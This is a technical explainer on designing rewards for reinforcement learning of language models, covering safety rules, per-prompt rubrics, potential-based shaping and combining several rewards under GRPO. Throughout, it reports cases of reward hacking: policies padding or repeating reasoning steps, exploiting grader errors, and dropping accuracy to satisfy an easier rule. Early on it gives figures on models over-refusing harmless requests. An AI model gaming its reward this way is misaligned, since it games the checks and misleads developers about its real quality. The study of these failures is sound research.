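| Training | Responses that were not unsafe | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

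F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights safety and helpfulness equally. The model trained on human safety data was the safest, with no unsafe responses, but it refused 15% of harmless requests. The rule-based model refused 3% of them and gave unsafe content in 2.7% of its responses. A developer who considers one unsafe response much worse than several needless refusals could reasonably choose the model trained on human data, despite its lower F1.

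The F1 scores also make the model trained only for helpfulness look almost as good as the rule-based one, because most of the prompts were harmless. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 rated 86% of the helpfulness-only model's responses safe, compared with 95% for the rule-based model and 99% for the one trained on human safety data.

The rule-based method needs much less human labour. When the team cut the human safety data to 518 responses, the model trained on them did worse on both measures than the one trained on the full set. Mu and colleagues caution that their guidelines were easy to split into explicit propositions, and that essay quality, for example, would be harder to split.

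A successor, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), applies graded rules to models that write out their reasoning, since the reasoning can contain harmful details even when the answer is a refusal. The reward is a weighted sum of four grades: whether the reasoning assesses the safety of the request, whether the whole output is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers safe help. Before training, a different language model writes guidance for the grader on each prompt, such as a list of harmful details that might appear in a response.

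### A rubric for each prompt

In many fields, what makes an answer good depends almost entirely on the question. Developers then give each prompt its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. The standard reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if output y meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Some rubrics give mistakes a negative weight. For these rubrics, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) divides by the sum of the positive weights only and clips the result to the same range.

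Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*. One question in their medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. The table applies a paraphrase of the rubric, with the weights from the experiments, to two invented answers. Answer A explains the calculation well and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk, but shows no calculation.

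| Criterion | Label | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why to correct only partly | Important | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows that the formula gives 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
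| Interprets the blood values | Optional | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Warns about overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | 5.3 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The answer with the risky dose scores higher. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, in which an output can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. To prevent this, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero whenever an output fails an essential criterion. Here both answers would get zero, because the rubric also labels the formula as essential. This safeguard works only if an answer must meet every essential criterion to be acceptable.

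Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using a reference answer to each. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, received only the question, while the grader, GPT-4o-mini, also received the rubric, which gave it indirect access to the reference answer. In the main baseline, the same grader gave a mark out of ten without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than this baseline on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

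A smaller experiment separates the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The team trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
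| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the grader a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric without a reference answer helped about as much as a reference answer alone. The model's rubrics performed about as well as the physicians', which matters for cost, but they still depended on good reference answers.

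Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so those labels did not help. The benefit of a rubric varied with the grader. A rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter grader, but by only 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter one.

### Criteria from documents, errors and experts

Reference answers are expensive in specialist fields, and work from 2026 explores other sources of grading criteria. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) starts from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A large language model reads each document and writes questions about it, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. During training, the grader receives the source passage and the rubric, so it can check facts against the passage. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives only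 the question, so it can't copy from the passage.

On unseen questions, the original model earned 26.1% of the available reward, a model trained with SFT on question–answer pairs from the same documents earned 41.8%, and the model trained with the grader's rewards earned 71.7%. The same grader scored all three models in this test.

The gains were smaller on benchmarks with fixed answers. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 2.8 on the harder MATH, and by 8.7 and 8.1 on two versions of GPQA. The original model scored 25.2% and 24.2% on GPQA, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of the improvement could come from better use of the answer format. All these results come from a single training run, and Bhattarai and colleagues did not test the SFT model on these benchmarks.

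Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* by building the rubric from a model's mistakes. They collected 200 wrong solutions from the policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each one with the correct answer and wrote a short description of the error, a keyword for the kind of problem where it occurs, and instructions for recognising it. During training, a smaller grader picks the keywords that fit a new solution and checks only for the errors listed under them. The reward is 1 if the solution has none of these errors and 0 otherwise. The grader has the list of errors, which the policy lacks, but it doesn't have the correct answer to the new problem.

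On competition mathematics, the policy solved 5.5% of the test problems before reinforcement learning. Training with a grader that only judged whether a solution was correct raised this to 10.5%, and adding the error list raised it to 15.2%. Training with a checker that had the correct answers to all 1,400 training problems gave 16.1%. The error list came close to that result while using one seventh as many correct answers for the reward. The comparison is somewhat generous, because each score is the method's best during training, measured on the same 340 problems used to monitor it. The error list method worked best with an added penalty for very short reasoning. On software repairs, accuracy rose from 0 to 2.5%, or only two of 80 problems.

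In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) of the investment company Vanguard derive the criteria from expert judgement. The policy rewrites a user's question as a search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained what made some better than others. The team condensed the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's intent (weight 0.35), keeping names and numbers (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). The grader receives the question, the rewrite and a description of each criterion, and gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points. Before training, the team checked these scores against held-out expert labels. The full reward mixes the rubric score with a programmed score for how well the query retrieves passages containing the known answer.

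| Method | Answer found in the top three passages | Groups with unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% | – |
| Success-or-failure reward | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded retrieval reward | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded retrieval reward and rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

The improvement is 6 points over the success-or-failure reward but only 2.1 points over no rewriting, because training on the success-or-failure reward made search worse than leaving the question alone. The last column gives the share of GRPO groups, sampled before training, in which the scores differed and so could teach the policy something. The graded retrieval reward produced far more such groups, but training on it did not improve search over the original question. Adding the rubric increased their number only slightly, so its benefit probably came from what the experts' criteria rewarded. The experiment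 used general-knowledge questions, and results on financial documents might differ.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes other work in which combining checkable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones gave better results than using either alone.

### Separate criteria or one overall judgement

Once a rubric exists, the grader can judge each criterion separately or read the whole list and give one mark. Mu and colleagues observed that language models classify single, specific properties more accurately than they apply a long set of guidelines. Bhattarai and colleagues add a statistical argument. If the grader's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, with variance τ², the variance of the weighted average is

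τ² · Σⱼ wⱼ² / (Σⱼ wⱼ)²

For the bicarbonate rubric this is τ²/6.4, so the random error in the reward is about 2.5 times smaller than in a single judgement. But a grader that prefers long answers will probably make the same mistake on every criterion, and averaging does not remove a shared error.

In a direct comparison using the same rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues found that a single mark out of ten gave the best results overall, and that fixed weights were harder to tune. One possible reason is that a grader giving an overall mark can treat a dangerous dose as decisive, while a weighted sum can't. However, separate scores let a developer trace a low reward to a particular criterion.

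Mu and colleagues use the grader's probability of a yes instead of its yes-or-no verdict, which should in principle give finer scores. However, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that confident graders give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so in practice the scores are almost binary.

A third option is to compare outputs with each other. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the original model as the grader. For each criterion, the grader compares every pair of outputs in a group, and an output's reward is the share of the others that it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another at regular intervals. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. A group of eight outputs has 28 pairs per criterion, and the number grows roughly with the square of the group size.

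For short stories, training worked much better when the grader compared stories than when it scored each one separately. With comparison, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 73.9% of the time, and three professional annotators preferred them 70.5% of the time. With separate scoring, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories 55.7% of the time. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more factual, comparing outputs improved the score by 14.6% and scoring them separately improved it by 13.4%.

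A fixed list of criteria can be enough, without a separate rubric for every prompt, if it reflects the field's common requirements and training introduces them gradually. Gunjal and colleagues had found that four generic criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. In the HealthBench experiment, however, Motwani and colleagues used 13 general criteria derived from HealthBench's own rubrics and got a 14.6% improvement, slightly more than the 13.5% from rubrics for each prompt. The improvement was only 8.3% when they applied a fixed rubric all at once.

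### Who marks the test

A gain is weaker evidence of improvement when the same grader supplies the rewards and scores the test, because the policy may have learned to produce what that grader scores highly. The studies differ in how well they avoid this problem.

| Study | Tests marked by the training grader | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Internal safety tests | Human raters, Llama Guard 2 |
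| Gunjal and colleagues | HealthBench | Multiple-choice questions |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | Unseen questions with rubrics | Four benchmarks with fixed answers |
| Sanders and colleagues | None | Answer matching, software tests |
| Bansal and colleagues | None | Search results, two other graders |
| Motwani and colleagues, stories | None | Three other models, human annotators |

Sharing a grader is less of a problem for Gunjal and colleagues' main HealthBench result than for the 71.7% that Bhattarai and colleagues reported, because physicians wrote the HealthBench test criteria independently of the training rubrics. In Bansal and colleagues' study, two graders not used in training marked the final answers without seeing the rubric. Adding the rubric to the reward raised the average mark from 0.743 to 0.755 on a 0-to-1 scale, a small but consistent gain.

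Policies can also learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* investigates this with three graders from other model families. Changing the grader can reveal criteria that the training grader wrongly marked as met. To find a requirement that the rubric omits, a judge must rate the answer without the rubric.

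## Rewarding partial progress without changing the goal

Checkers and graders usually score a finished output, and GRPO applies that one score to every token. If only three of an order's 150 tokens are wrong, training needs many samples to identify them. The model also has nothing to learn from until one of its outputs succeeds. The chemistry model ether0, for example, stayed at 0% on one task for a long time.

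Long tasks make this worse because good and bad decisions share one score. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit film trailers with software tools. A judge model labelled each turn of the untrained model's sessions as positive, neutral or negative. In the shot-selection task, 55% of turns were positive and 9% negative. In Fine Cut, which involved adding sound and transitions and took 87 turns on average, 17% were positive and 36% negative. Training on the end reward alone raised the Fine Cut score by 0.05, compared with at least 0.15 on each of the three shorter tasks. The mixture of good and bad turns may explain part of the difference, although the tasks also use different scoring methods.

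Reward shaping adds rewards for partial progress. The hospital could reward the model for each field it completes, or for citing a guideline. But the model may learn to collect these rewards instead of writing good orders.

### Shaping with a potential

In a classic example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

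Klassen (2016) gives a small example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move loses the agent 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in total, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than it would by reaching the goal.

The solution is to charge for lost progress at the same rate. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

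F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each position, so shaping adds 3 to the reward for a move forward and subtracts 3 for a move back. Going back and forth therefore loses 2 points, the same as without shaping.

The theorem states that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged. For a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

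[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})]

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever the task can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking the same.

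The requirement about endings is easy to overlook, but in tasks of finite length it is the only condition Φ must meet, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). Φ can otherwise be inaccurate. It can even change during training, as long as the value added on entering a state is the same value subtracted on leaving it. *Length Value Model* (2026) still recommends freezing the potential, because the standard guarantee does not directly cover one that changes along with the policy.

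Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to designers who have some kinds of that knowledge. Rewarding a milestone only once prevents the model from circling back to collect the reward again, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which policy scores best. A bonus for every step can also favour delaying the end of the task.

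### What a potential does under GRPO

A true potential has no effect when GRPO scores whole outputs. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and γ is normally 1, so the shaping rewards for a whole output sum to −Φ(prompt). All outputs in a GRPO group share a prompt, so their scores all shift by the same amount. Subtracting the group mean removes this shift, and the standard deviation does not change. The shift also cancels in the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, because it multiplies every output's weight by the same factor.

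Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps to explain why. Some older algorithms keep a table of estimates of how good each action is, and the paper shows that shaping with a potential produces the same updates in them as starting from better estimates. GRPO has no such table, so there are no estimates for the potential to improve.

The medication orders show the difference between a potential and a bonus. Suppose again that the end reward depends only on the dose. The hospital considers two additions:

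- A bonus of 0.5 for any order that cites a guideline.
- A potential of 0.2 for each completed field, out of five. It drops to zero when the order ends, so a complete order earns 0.2 five times and then loses 1.0.

The table gives the total reward for four sampled orders, with the advantage in brackets.

| Order | End reward only | With citation bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dose, guideline cited | 1 (+1.00) | 1.5 (+1.51) | 1 (+1.00) |
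| Safe dose, no guideline | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.30) | 1 (+1.00) |
| Overdose, guideline cited | 0 (−1.00) | 0.5 (−0.90) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Overdose, guideline cited | 0 (−1.00) | 0.5 (−0.90) | 0 (−1.00) |

The bonus cuts the advantage of the safe order without a citation from +1.00 to +0.30. It does more harm when all four orders in a group are overdoses and only one cites a guideline, because that overdose then gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only success in a group of four would get. The potential doesn't change any of the advantages.

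Omitting the final deduction turns the potential into an ordinary bonus. The orders would then score 2.0, 1.8, 1.0 and 1.0, with advantages of +1.21, +0.77, −0.99 and −0.99, so training would again favour citations. *TACO* (2026) describes a practical method that departs from the theorem. It scores a tool call by how much the call improves the answer the model would give if stopped at that point. This score is a difference in potential, but it covers only one stretch of the output, so its total can vary between outputs with the same prompt. The paper therefore uses the theorem to argue for the form of the reward and claims no guarantee for the full method.

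A bonus that changes the advantages of whole outputs changes what training optimises, sometimes intentionally. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to prefer clear and efficient reasoning among solutions that all reached the right answer. Using its scores in reinforcement learning improved results by up to 3.9%.

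Adding rewards can also make results much worse. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 extra reward functions for school mathematics and tested each in a short training run. Adding some of the best to rewards for format and correctness raised the F1 score from 0.609 to 0.795, while adding five chosen at random lowered it to 0.047. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the team used the same test questions to choose the best rewards and to report the final score.

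### Where a potential can help

A potential can help if training gives different parts of an output different credit. Suppose half of the orders a model writes for a chart pass the dose check. Once the model has named a suitable drug, 60% of continuations pass, and once it has written an excessive dose, none do. If the potential is the chance of passing, the drug field gets +0.1, the dose field gets −0.6 and the remaining fields get nothing. The penalty goes to the dose field, whereas ordinary GRPO would apply it to every token.

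A useful potential has to distinguish promising partial outputs from unpromising ones. Counting completed fields would not do this. If each field gets credit only for its own change in potential, it earns 0.2 whether it is right or wrong, and the final deduction falls on the closing bracket. If each field's credit also includes later rewards and deductions, the count makes no difference when comparing orders that have completed the same number of fields.

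Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, estimate the chance of success directly. Their method works as follows:

1. They cut each solution to a mathematics problem into segments, at points where the model was most uncertain about the next token.
2. At each cut, they make the model answer immediately, in at most 16 tokens, and repeat this several times. The share of correct answers is the potential.
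3. Each segment's advantage is the end reward plus 0.3 times the change in potential across the segment.
4. They then give the more uncertain tokens in the segment a larger share of its advantage.

Ai and colleagues compared this with GRPO on three models. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 52.1% to 54.7%, from 55.6% to 59.4% and from 74.4% to 77.5%, and the solutions became 23% to 32% shorter. Training with each solution cut into eight segments took 17% more compute than training with a single segment.

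The solutions are shorter because the method deliberately departs from the theorem by lowering the discount factor from 1 to 0.9 as a segment gets longer. A long segment that leaves the chance of success unchanged at 80% therefore has a shaping term of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08. Ai and colleagues prove that a correct solution still outscores an incorrect one as long as the weight on the shaping term is below 0.5. Their ablations varied the minimum discount between 0.7 and 0.95, so they don't show how much of the accuracy gain would have occurred without discounting. At 0.7, performance collapsed, apparently because the model cut its reasoning short to avoid the penalty.

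Ai and colleagues also tested an earlier method, MRT, which gives each segment a bonus equal to the end reward minus the potential at the start of the segment. MRT also shortened solutions, but its average accuracy was close to GRPO's on two of the three models. Late in training, the potential began to fall more often between segments. Ai and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to get into difficulty because recovering earned larger bonuses. The evidence for this is weak, because under MRT's formula the segment that causes the difficulty earns no extra bonus for doing so.

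### Scoring each step for correctness

Most step-level rewards are not potentials. A process reward model is a model trained to judge each step of a solution. Designers have used its scores in several ways, most obviously by adding them up. The total then depends on the number of steps, so ten mediocre steps worth 0.5 each score higher than four perfect steps worth 1 each.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on human judgements of individual steps and used it to train three Qwen models. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed almost at once. In one solution they analyse, three opening steps that only planned the work scored well, while some later steps contained errors and scored badly. Training on such solutions taught the model to plan without solving the problem.

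They then replaced the sum with the lowest score among the steps, so extra steps could not raise the overall score. Training on step scores alone then matched training on rewards for correct final answers, with about 30% of the training steps. Their best model combined step scores with a small proportion of answer-based rewards and averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks. Some policies still exploited the step scores by learning to write solutions with a single step or none.

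In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a process reward model that explains its judgement of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Using only the verdict as the reward, they reached an average of 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for rewards based on known correct answers. The benefit of a process reward model therefore need not come from step-level credit. Most of the gain came from the written explanations, since a version that judged each step without explaining reached 44.1%.

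On three of the benchmarks, where answer-based rewards gave 38%, they also compared four ways of using the model's judgements. The verdict alone gave 41.1%. The best result, 44.0%, came from ignoring correct steps in solutions that scored below average and incorrect steps in solutions that scored above average. The worst of the four based 60% of the reward on the verdict and 40% on the share of steps judged correct.

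The last method taught the model to pad its solutions. A solution that took 19 steps early in training took 39 by update 270, with simple additions split into several calculations. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds only about 0.01 to the reward. But when all the solutions in a group get the same verdict, their rewards differ only because of the share of correct steps, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even this small difference into a full-sized advantage.

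A formula that divided each step's reward by the number of steps had the opposite effect, and the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Even the best-scoring method led to padding unless Rahman and colleagues penalized the number of steps.

A model can gain reward by repeating a step as well as by splitting one. *Chart-RVR* (2025) reports that a model trained to read charts wrote several identical steps to collect reward, which could make training collapse and not recover. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model received process reward when its critiques resembled human ones. Late in a long training run, it repeated the same critique many times, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the grader to check for repetition. A potential that counted distinct points would have removed the incentive,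 because repeating a point would not increase it.

Step scores can also diverge from the success rate without such obvious tricks. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a run in which the process reward kept rising after the success rate had begun to fall. Training several reward models on different parts of the data did not help, because the policy's scores rose under all of them.

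### Phasing out a bonus

Another option is to use a bonus early in training, when successes are rare, and then remove it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on trailer editing. A judge model scored every turn, and the training program compared each score with those of other sessions at the same turn, then added the result to the session's advantage with a weight of 0.5. The weight stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates in one run and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 in another.

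| Training | Score, all tasks | Score, Fine Cut | Sessions cut off | Tool calls per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 61.4 |
| End reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52.2 |
| Turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 165.8 |
| Turn scores, phased out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 99.5 |

With the fixed weight, the model kept gathering evidence and often ran out of its allowance before delivering anything. Its turn scores rose while its end reward fell. Phasing out the turn scores gave the best overall result, but almost all of the improvement over the end reward alone came from Fine Cut. On the three shorter tasks, phasing out averaged 0.568 and the end reward alone averaged 0.559.

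Two details weaken the result. The model that graded Fine Cut in the final test had also supplied the end reward during training, although the same is true for the run it is compared with. Zhao and colleagues chose when to remove the turn scores after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong around update 30, so a developer with a new task would probably need a similar trial run to find the right moment. DeepSeek's researchers did the opposite with R1, adding exploitable preference scores only near the end of training.

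Once the weight reaches zero, training again optimizes only the original goal, but the policy keeps what it learned from the bonus until further training changes it. In the trailer experiment, after 20 updates without turn scores, the model still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the one trained on the end reward alone. More of its sessions also ran out of allowance. Some of these habits may have helped on Fine Cut, where careful inspection is useful.

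The end reward corrects a habit only if the habit affects the score. Suppose a citation bonus raises the share of orders that cite a guideline from 50% to 99.9%, and the hospital then removes the bonus. Safe orders score 1 with or without a citation, so the end reward doesn't push the share back down. Only a KL penalty would slowly pull it back towards 50%, and setting β to zero removes that penalty. A bonus kept too long can also leave the model ordering only overdoses, all well cited. Every group would then score zero, so the end reward would have no successes to reinforce.

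## Adding several rules into one reward

The usual way to combine several rules is a weighted sum of their scores, as in a rubric. Under GRPO, the weights often don't reflect how much each rule counts in training, because the algorithm rescales the total within each group. If the hospital gives a safe dose a weight of 1 and a short note a weight of 0.1, a safe dose often won't count ten times as much as a short note.

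### What a weight does after normalisation

The table applies these two weights to three groups of four orders.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and short, safe and long, overdose and short, overdose and long | 1.1, 1.0, 0.1, 0 | +1.09, +0.90, −0.90, −1.09 |
| All safe, one short | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All overdoses, one short | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

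The weights work as intended in the first group, where scores on both rules vary. In the last group, the overdose with the short note gets +1.73, the same as a lone overdose with a citation got under the citation bonus. A brevity weight of 0.001 would give the same result.

Even when both rules vary, their influence depends on how widely their scores spread. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in a large group the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

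(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. For uncorrelated rewards this reduces to σᵢ/σ. Suppose a grader's scores for guideline support cluster between 0.8 and 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.04, while the pass-or-fail dose score has a standard deviation of 0.5. With equal weights, the advantage has a correlation of nearly 1 with the dose score and only 0.08 with guideline support. Guideline support would need a weight 12.5 times as large for both rules to have equal influence, and the right factor would change as the policy changed. In a numerical example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of the summed rewards accounts for 91% of the variance of the total.

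Ichihara and colleagues, for example, trained three small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using a reward that added an accuracy score to a readability score. The readability score varied more. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its translations was an English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

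### Normalising each rule separately

MO-GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately, then adds the results, so multiplying one reward by ten no longer changes the advantage. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. When Llama was trained with this method, GPT-4o-mini rated its translations as better 68.8% of the time. MO-GRPO also beat GRPO on the other two models.

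Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, add a second step that normalises the combined advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rules. They explain the benefit with two outputs and two pass-or-fail rules. Suppose the first output meets neither rule. If the second output meets one rule, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO gives it an advantage of 0.71. If it meets both rules, the totals are 0 and 2, and GRPO again gives it 0.71. Normalising each rule separately gives 0.71 for one rule and 1.41 for two. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of outputs. The formula used for the medication orders would give 1 in place of 0.71.)

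Normalising each rule's scores separately doesn't preserve every distinction between outputs. Liu and colleagues also consider three outputs that each meet exactly one of the two rules, and expect GDPO to give them nonzero advantages. With equal weights it gives them zero, as GRPO does, because each output's normalised scores for the two rules are opposites and cancel.

In their experiments on calling software tools, Liu and colleagues trained each model five times. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains for a 3-billion-parameter model were smaller: 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct formatting. GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached similar accuracy to ordinary GRPO but never learned the format.

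The cost of separate normalisation is that a rare violation of a trivial rule can outweigh a serious one. Suppose 16 orders contain eight safe doses and eight overdoses, and only one order, a safe one, has a note that is too long. The brevity rule alone gives that order a normalised score of −√15, or about −3.9. *TAP* (2026) derives the general value, −√(G − 1) for a single violation among G outputs, for penalties large enough to dominate the total. A pass-or-fail rule normalised on its own gives this value whatever the size of the penalty. With equal weights, the combined scores before the batch step are:

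- +1.26 for a safe order with a short note
- −0.74 for an overdose with a short note
- −2.87 for the safe order with the long note

Training would therefore push harder against the safe order than against the overdoses. A plain weighted sum can't rank them this way as long as the dose has the larger weight. With separate normalisation, the brevity weight would have to be below 0.48 to rank the safe order above the overdoses. If the group had 64 orders, with half of them still safe, the weight would have to be below 0.25.

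Graded scores create a similar problem when they differ only slightly within a group. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommender whose reward was the share of 40 people who had named an item. When only one output in a group earned any reward, a vote from one person could count as much as votes from all 40. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. Another model trained without trouble after the researchers added a length control, so they call the problem a worst case.

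*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of rules that the policy already follows. It multiplies each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the rule's average score in the batch, from 0 to 1, and γ sets the strength of the discount. If the 16 orders were typical of the batch, γ = 1 would multiply the brevity weight by 0.06 and the dose weight by 0.5. The safe order with the long note would then score +0.26 and the overdoses −0.48.

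On mathematics problems with a length limit, this discount gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on one training run per method. Over-length answers became more common in 10 of the 15, but never exceeded 1.7%. In a separate test with two or three runs per method, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give shorter answers. Its accuracy fell from 47.8% before training to 33.2% with GRPO and 42.6% with GDPO, but rose to 49.9% with the discount (with a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs). All three methods cut the average length by more than half, so the discount's main advantage was that the model kept its accuracy.

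Automatic weights depend on what their formula measures. A rule that no order can fully satisfy keeps a large weight under the discount because its average score stays low. *DVAO* (2026) sets weights from each reward's variance and notes that this may favour a reward that is merely noisy.

### Why easy rules win

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with two pass-or-fail rewards, one for answering a mathematics problem correctly and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. In the training curves for a smaller version of the model, the length score was almost perfect within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first and recovered later. Length may be easier to learn because a model can shorten every answer in much the same way, whereas each problem needs its own solution.

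In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) use a simple mathematical model to explain why training can keep favoring the easy rule. In the model, a policy can answer briefly or carefully. Brief answers always earn the brevity reward and are correct 10% of the time. Careful answers are correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. With equal weights, a brief answer earns 1.10 on average and a careful one 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update then moves all the probability to brief answers, even if the policy starts out nine times as likely to answer carefully.

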